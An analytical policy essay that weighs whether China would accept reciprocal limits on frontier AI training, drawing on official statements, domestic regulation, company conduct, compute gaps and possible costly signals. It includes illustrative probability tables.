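China risked little by supporting a treaty on autonomous weapons, because Russia was likely to block one anyway. It is similarly unclear whether China's calls for human control of AI in general show that it would accept limits itself. The question matters in Washington because of an argument that Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports hearing often: America cannot slow down unless China does, and China won't. Most of the evidence on whether China would slow down comes from public statements by its officials and experts, and some kinds of statement are much better evidence than others.

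### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make and abandon without losing anything. A costly signal is a statement or act that requires a party to give something up, so the party is unlikely to make it without meaning it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI and advises governments to make pledges that would hurt them politically, reputationally or financially if they backed down.

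Words alone are weak evidence when the speaker has a reason to mislead, a problem that *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, tries to solve. China has such a reason because it wants other countries, especially developing ones, to see it as a responsible power, and it would want this whether or not it was prepared to stop a training run.

An act is evidence that a government sincerely wants limits only if it would be worse for an insincere government than for a sincere one. Admitting inspectors meets this test, because inspections would be disastrous for a state that plans to break the rules but only a nuisance to one that keeps them. Spending money on WAICO's headquarters in Shanghai does not, because a government that wanted only influence over AI rules would pay for it as willingly as one that wanted limits.

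An example with invented probabilities illustrates how much difference this makes. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China is sincere, meaning that it would accept and observe a limit on frontier training that also bound the United States. The official then revises that probability after seeing what China does.

| What China does | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Odds of sincerity multiply by | Official's belief, starting from 30% |
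|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a general call for human control | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 33% |
| Accepts inspectors | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 81% |
| Refuses inspectors | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 18% |

The general call hardly changes the official's estimate, because almost any government would make it. Accepting inspectors multiplies the odds that the government is sincere by ten. Refusing them is much weaker evidence, because sincere governments also have military and commercial secrets to protect, and half of them refuse in this example.

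The number of Chinese statements calling for human control is a poor measure of China's willingness to accept reciprocal limits, because the statements are not independent. Ten independent calls would raise the official's belief from 30 to 58 percent. But lower bodies repeat what Xi has said, so a tenth call adds almost no evidence to the first.

But a warning in *Qiushi* that AI might threaten human survival is probably more informative than a speech at the UN, because the journal's readers are Chinese officials, and a government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have little reason to alarm its own officials. The warning shows that people near the leadership take the danger seriously, but they could still refuse every limit.

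### Willing if everyone is bound

The most hopeful interpretation is that China would join a limit that bound all countries equally. MIRI comes closest to holding this view. In its July 2026 memo, it states that China has consistently signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017, and it presents a collection of quotations as showing a desire to coordinate. In one of them, from Davos, Ding Xuexiang offered to discuss "robust rules" with all countries under the UN. That goes further than his remark about brakes, but an offer to discuss rules still commits China to little.

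Leicht and Singer (2026), analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, argue in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that Beijing probably rejected the September proposals for geopolitical reasons, including its fierce opposition to containment, and that its position is probably not permanent. They expect the position may change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Singer had written for Carnegie in May that 2026 was a much better time than 2024 for the two countries to talk.

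The timing of the official attacks, described in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026), is the best evidence for this interpretation. In June and July, Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies said that safety might require deliberately slowing down. Some mainstream Chinese media covered this, but the government made no official statement. The official attacks began only in September, when Amodei combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls and a warning about the Chinese Communist Party. If officials had objected to slowing down itself, they could have said so in the previous two months.

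Sheehan and Zhuang also report that, in private conversations, some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed interest in pacing as one response to frontier risks. They stress that the wider community is sceptical of the idea. Outsiders can't check these conversations, and the people who talk to American researchers may be unusually sympathetic to American concerns. The report is still useful because ministries consult these people.

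According to a column in Jewish World Review, Concordia AI's annual report on AI safety in China finds that concern has shifted from what systems can say to what they can do, and that monthly output of papers on frontier safety grew by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Chinese experts evidently think the subject is worth studying, but these findings do not establish that the state would sign any agreement.

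### Talking to slow the leader

Sceptics in Washington suspect that China talks about safety because it is behind and wants to slow the American laboratories, loosen the chip controls, or both. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* reports that American diplomats complain that China has long manipulated dialogue for political gain. It gives the example of the climate talks that Beijing ended in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan.

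Matt Sheehan supports talks but insists that they must not become a way for China to trade more safety for chips. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that making AI safe is a hard and changing problem, and that a government that works on it only as a concession to a rival will do it badly. He thinks the United States should walk away if such a trade is all Chinese officials want.

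However, a government with this strategy should have welcomed the offers to slow down that the heads of the leading American companies made in the summer of 2026. Instead, China said nothing in July and condemned "fear-mongering" in September. It may have withheld support to avoid drawing attention to its own pace, but that concern would also limit how actively it could pursue the strategy. China also kept talking after Washington tightened its chip rules in November, which would be odd if it valued the talks mainly as a way to get chips.

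A milder suspicion, that Beijing would hold talks even if it never meant to accept a limit, is probably correct. Talks require little of China, make it look responsible and may one day bring concessions. The existence of the dialogue is therefore little evidence of whether China would accept reciprocal limits.

### A seat at the table and no limits

The remaining interpretation is that China wants to influence the rules but will accept none that hinder its growth. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Fortune that Xi regards AI as a rare opportunity to change which countries lead in technology. He said China "does not need U.S. permission" to speed up or slow down its spending on AI (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). If he is right, even an equal treaty would be unattractive to China, since it would give another country a say over China's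 pace.

*It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes AI as crucial to what the Chinese government calls "comprehensive national power". It also quotes Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who works on technology at the think tank, on the priority China gives to applying AI. A government that regards AI as crucial to national power will be reluctant to limit it, but one that mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals, which is the purpose of AI Plus, could give up the largest training runs without losing much of what it wants.

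Other specialists take neither side. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that Xi wants a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, but that an agreement is "a long way" off because the two countries have not settled basic matters such as which models to test. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), which collects experts' views from two days after Amodei's essay, adds in the rest of its title that readers should not count the two leaders out either.

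The three interpretations would lead one to expect different things from China in 2026:

| Event | If it would accept equal limits | If it wants to slow the leader | If it wants influence without limits | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American calls to slow down, June and July | Cautious interest | Applause | Silence or dismissal | No official statement |
| Amodei's essay with chip controls, September | Attacks on the controls | Attacks on the controls | Attacks on the controls and the slowdown | Attacks mostly on how he treated China |
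| Tighter American chip rules, 16 November | Talks continue | Threats to end the talks | Talks continue | Xi asked for coordination three days later |
| Founding of WAICO, July | A body that can check compliance | A forum for complaints about chips | A body that spreads AI and shapes rules | A body that cannot inspect or penalise |

No row favours the suspicion that China is mainly trying to slow America. The first and last rows best fit a desire for influence. The September replies fit a willingness to accept equal limits slightly better than a wish to avoid all limits, but this is weak evidence for choosing between the two. Both may also be true of different people. Gao Wen, who calls development "paramount", has some access to the government, and so do the advisers who told Sheehan and Zhuang that pacing interested them. The leadership has not had to choose between these views because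 nobody has offered it an equal limit.

### What domestic regulation shows

China's domestic conduct is often better evidence than the speeches it gives abroad. It can show whether the state could halt frontier development and whether it wants to, which are separate questions.

China's compulsory filing of generative AI services, which includes a security assessment, is the strongest evidence that it could enforce limits. Sheehan calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world and thinks they have not dramatically slowed innovation. Regulators already have staff, test methods and an industry used to asking permission, and the government could build on these if it wanted to license training runs.

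The filing system is less encouraging as evidence that China is willing to limit frontier AI. It began as a way to protect the Party's control of information, and the state has shown that it will delay products for that purpose. But the interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, expressly exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China. The system therefore shows a willingness to restrain AI that threatens political order, but not research that might produce an uncontrollable model.

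The AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law is even weaker evidence. In a single article, the legislature supported algorithm research, promoted computing infrastructure, and called for better ethical norms and closer risk monitoring. The clause imposed no new duties, so any of the three kinds of government could have passed it.

China's regulators have abruptly stopped whole industries before. In 2021 the government banned Bitcoin mining, which, like AI training, uses large buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from almost half that spring to zero by July. A few months later it was back to about a fifth, because miners were operating in secret.

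Beijing can close an industry within weeks once the leadership decides to, even at considerable cost to local economies, but it is less able to keep that industry closed. Enforcement in China tends to come in campaigns, and when a campaign ends, companies and the local officials who depend on them for growth have good reason to look for ways around the rule. Frontier AI training would be harder to hide than cryptocurrency mining, because the chips have to be close together and connected. Still, a foreign government would be unwise to treat a decree from Beijing as proof of compliance, and it would have reason to want inspectors even if the leadership were entirely sincere.

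### What companies show

Chinese companies' safety commitments are voluntary, and the companies that made promises in Seoul were slow to fulfil them. Tech Policy Press reported an evaluation in which Moonshot's model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help making bioweapons less reliably than American models did. Training a model to refuse such requests is one of the easiest safety measures a company can take, so a company that neglects it seems unlikely to stop a training run voluntarily.

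This counts against relying on companies' promises, but much less against relying on the state's. A government can be willing to bind its companies by treaty because they do not restrain themselves. A case in which the authorities punished a company for breaking a safety commitment, or clearly decided not to, would be better evidence about the state.

The Chinese authorities evidently had the chance to stop the release of an open model near the frontier, which cannot be recalled once it spreads, and chose not to. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it had become the first Chinese model to overtake Anthropic's most advanced model on a coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China (2026). In Shanghai on 17 July, Xi encouraged open source. Some developers would resent any attempt to restrict open models. *Trump and Xi not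 likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that Shengyu Liu, an engineer at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote in September that frontier intelligence should be available to everyone in an open and inexpensive form, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

The China AI Safety and Development Association is weaker evidence that China would accept reciprocal limits than its name suggests. It cannot halt AI development, and setting it up required little of the government. China would have equal reason to want such a body whether it meant to negotiate limits or only to attend the meetings.

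### The pursuit of self-improving AI

The open pursuit of recursive self-improvement seems to be the conduct that weighs most heavily against willingness. Zhipu is the clearest case. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, its co-founder Tang Jie announced that one of the company's models had spent two weeks improving the infrastructure it runs on and had tripled its throughput. He wrote that the company was still far from recursive self-improvement but that the smallest loop already existed. 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) adds that Zhipu had just raised 33.5 billion yuan and earmarked 60 percent, about 20 billion, for recursive self-improvement. The next model is to train in environments that the current one has built.

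Other Chinese developers have aims similar to Zhipu's. Chow's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) described Chinese developers in June as trying to close the gap with Anthropic on self-improvement. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) reported that researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published a five-stage plan in September titled "The Last AI Built by Humans". Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of a May meeting with investors revealed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts across most fields.

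The practice is more cautious than the titles suggest. Tang says people still set the goals and review every high-risk change, and Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that he sees new risks for human oversight in the method he is promoting. In October, the technology site 雷峰网 concluded in *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统* that nobody in China yet dares to let AI alter a model's weights directly, though everyone is using it to improve the systems used to produce models. This caution could be a matter of principle, or the technique may not work well enough yet.

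The state could surely stop this work if it chose to, and officials can learn of Zhipu's plans from the company's notice to investors. But the state has shown no willingness to stop it, even after *Qiushi* warned about an intelligence explosion.

But Beijing's tolerance of Zhipu's project is only weak evidence that it would reject a *reciprocal* limit. A government that would accept a limit only if its rivals did would let its laboratories continue until there was an agreement, and so would a government that rejected all limits. The chance that Beijing tolerates the project might be 0.95 if it is sincere and 0.99 if it is not, so its tolerance barely changes the odds that it is sincere. The same reasoning applies to the United States, where companies that have called for a slowdown still train larger models. Racing without an agreement is evidence that a country will not stop alone, as China's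 advisers have said of China.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers, who can leave the hard work on alignment and security to the Americans and then build on it. Companies that think this way have a reason to dislike even equal limits, because they believe the Americans are already dealing with the danger. If their leaders have persuaded officials of this, China may underestimate what it would gain from a treaty.

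### How being behind in computing power changes the incentives

China has far fewer advanced chips and data centres than the United States. Whether this gives it a reason to refuse limits depends on the kind of limit.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the largest American training run uses 8 units of computing power and the largest Chinese run uses 2, and that both double every year. A freeze at today's levels would keep the ratio at four to one for as long as it lasted. A common cap of 10 units would stop American growth in about four months but would not affect Chinese laboratories for about two years and four months. For the two years in between, the cap would limit only the leader. A follower that considered only the size of training runs should therefore reject the freeze and readily accept the cap.

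China's nuclear history fits this pattern well. In 1963 China denounced the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which would have kept it from acquiring a technology its rivals already had. It exploded its first bomb the next year. In September 1996, two months after completing its last series of tests, it signed a stricter treaty banning all nuclear tests. By then it had less to lose, because it had learned much of what it needed to know.

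The comparison suggests that China might wait. Tong Zhao, a specialist on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century have made officials wary of deals that could lock the country into second-tier status. If they expect Chinese chips to improve, they have another reason to wait until their negotiating position is stronger. That expectation has some basis. Tang says that Zhipu now runs its models for customers on a cluster of more than 100,000 domestic chips, though he also complains of scarce memory, narrow connections between chips and documentation so poor that his engineers often had to guess.

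A cap on training would also leave the gap in total computing power. If two countries have equally capable models but one has the chips to run four times as many copies, that country still has an advantage, especially once the copies do research. A follower that learns by studying the leader's models would have less to learn from once the leader stopped, so it might take longer to reach the cap than the example implies.

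On the other hand, waiting is dangerous for the weaker side if AI starts to improve itself quickly. More chips would then mean more automated researchers, and the American lead could grow faster than China could close it. A government that expected this should want a limit as soon as possible, on almost any equal terms. According to Sheehan's account in Thompson, Scott Bessent has said that it is all over for America if China wins. If Xi believed the same about an American victory, he would have an enormous incentive to agree to a limit on both countries.

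He may well not believe it. Sheehan tells Thompson that Americans debating AI treat each new development as a sign that AGI is approaching, while China's political leaders have not reached that conclusion. Sheehan himself doubts that superintelligence would give anybody a decisive advantage. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds that the latest Five-Year Plan treats AGI separately from general-purpose large models, so Beijing is no longer ignoring the idea. But Chinese scientists mostly expect AGI to arrive gradually, through robots that learn from the physical world, rather than through a sudden explosion in software. jacquesthibs similarly has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

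China's willingness to negotiate therefore depends less on the size of its disadvantage than on how quickly its leaders expect AI to improve. If they expect slow progress, they can plan to catch up before negotiating. If they saw evidence that American or Chinese models were rapidly improving themselves, the same disadvantage would be a reason to negotiate early. This possibility is the main reason to take seriously Leicht and Singer's prediction that Beijing's position may change.

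### What would count as strong evidence

Some possible acts would be very hard to explain unless China were willing to accept a reciprocal limit:

- It publishes a draft treaty that contains a number, and the number is low enough to stop a Chinese laboratory within a year or two. The draft would also have to survive the four questions that exposed the weakness of its weapons proposal.
- It lets foreign experts examine the records of a Chinese data centre or test an unreleased Chinese model.
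- It passes a law under which a regulator can stop training, not just the launch of a product, and uses the law against a national champion such as Zhipu.
- It tells Washington about a serious accident in a Chinese laboratory before anyone else has found out.
- It keeps an AI channel open through a crisis over Taiwan.

China's strongest signal would be to accept an equal limit while the American chip controls stayed in force. But that would require it to give up its objection to a technology blockade, so not accepting such a limit would be very weak evidence that it rejects reciprocal limits.

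The evidence against willingness could be equally strong:

- China turns down a written American offer of an equal, verified limit that comes without new export controls.
- It demands looser chip controls in return for merely reporting accidents.
- It accepts a limit and then hides a large training run.
- It insists on a definition of dangerous AI that no Chinese project could ever meet.

Most of these tests need somebody to act first. Whether China would reject an equal offer can't be tested until somebody makes one. Leicht and Singer note that verification science is still at an early stage, so a government willing to admit inspectors could not yet be sure what they should inspect. Funding joint research on verification would be a smaller and earlier signal. An insincere government might fund it too, but it would be helping to build tools that could later expose it.

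Further speeches, conferences, new WAICO members and vague American reports of agreement would add little evidence that China is willing to accept reciprocal limits. According to jacquesthibs, Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", but neither man would face any consequences if the guardrails never appeared.

Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now. He instead recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own reasons and the two exchange methods of testing for dangerous abilities. He does not ask either side to trust the other's promises, but he thinks the talks can still show whether Chinese officials have put serious thought and effort into a particular risk. A detailed explanation of how a laboratory tests for sabotage is harder to fake than a sentence about human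 control, because the official giving it must at least have learned about the testing.

China may soon face a domestic test of its willingness to limit frontier AI. Tang Jie predicted in June that China would have a model equal to Anthropic's Claude Mythos before the end of the year. Fear of Mythos's hacking abilities led the White House to introduce what ChinaTalk calls a "de facto" system of advance approval for frontier models, and ChinaTalk asks whether Xi would license a Chinese equivalent, lock it down or let its developer release it. If Beijing allows the release of the weights, it will have put the spread of Chinese technology ahead of a danger that its own state security minister has described. Blocking the release would mean giving up something Xi has publicly praised, but the company could still train a successor, so only an order to stop training would be direct evidence that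 China is prepared to limit frontier development.
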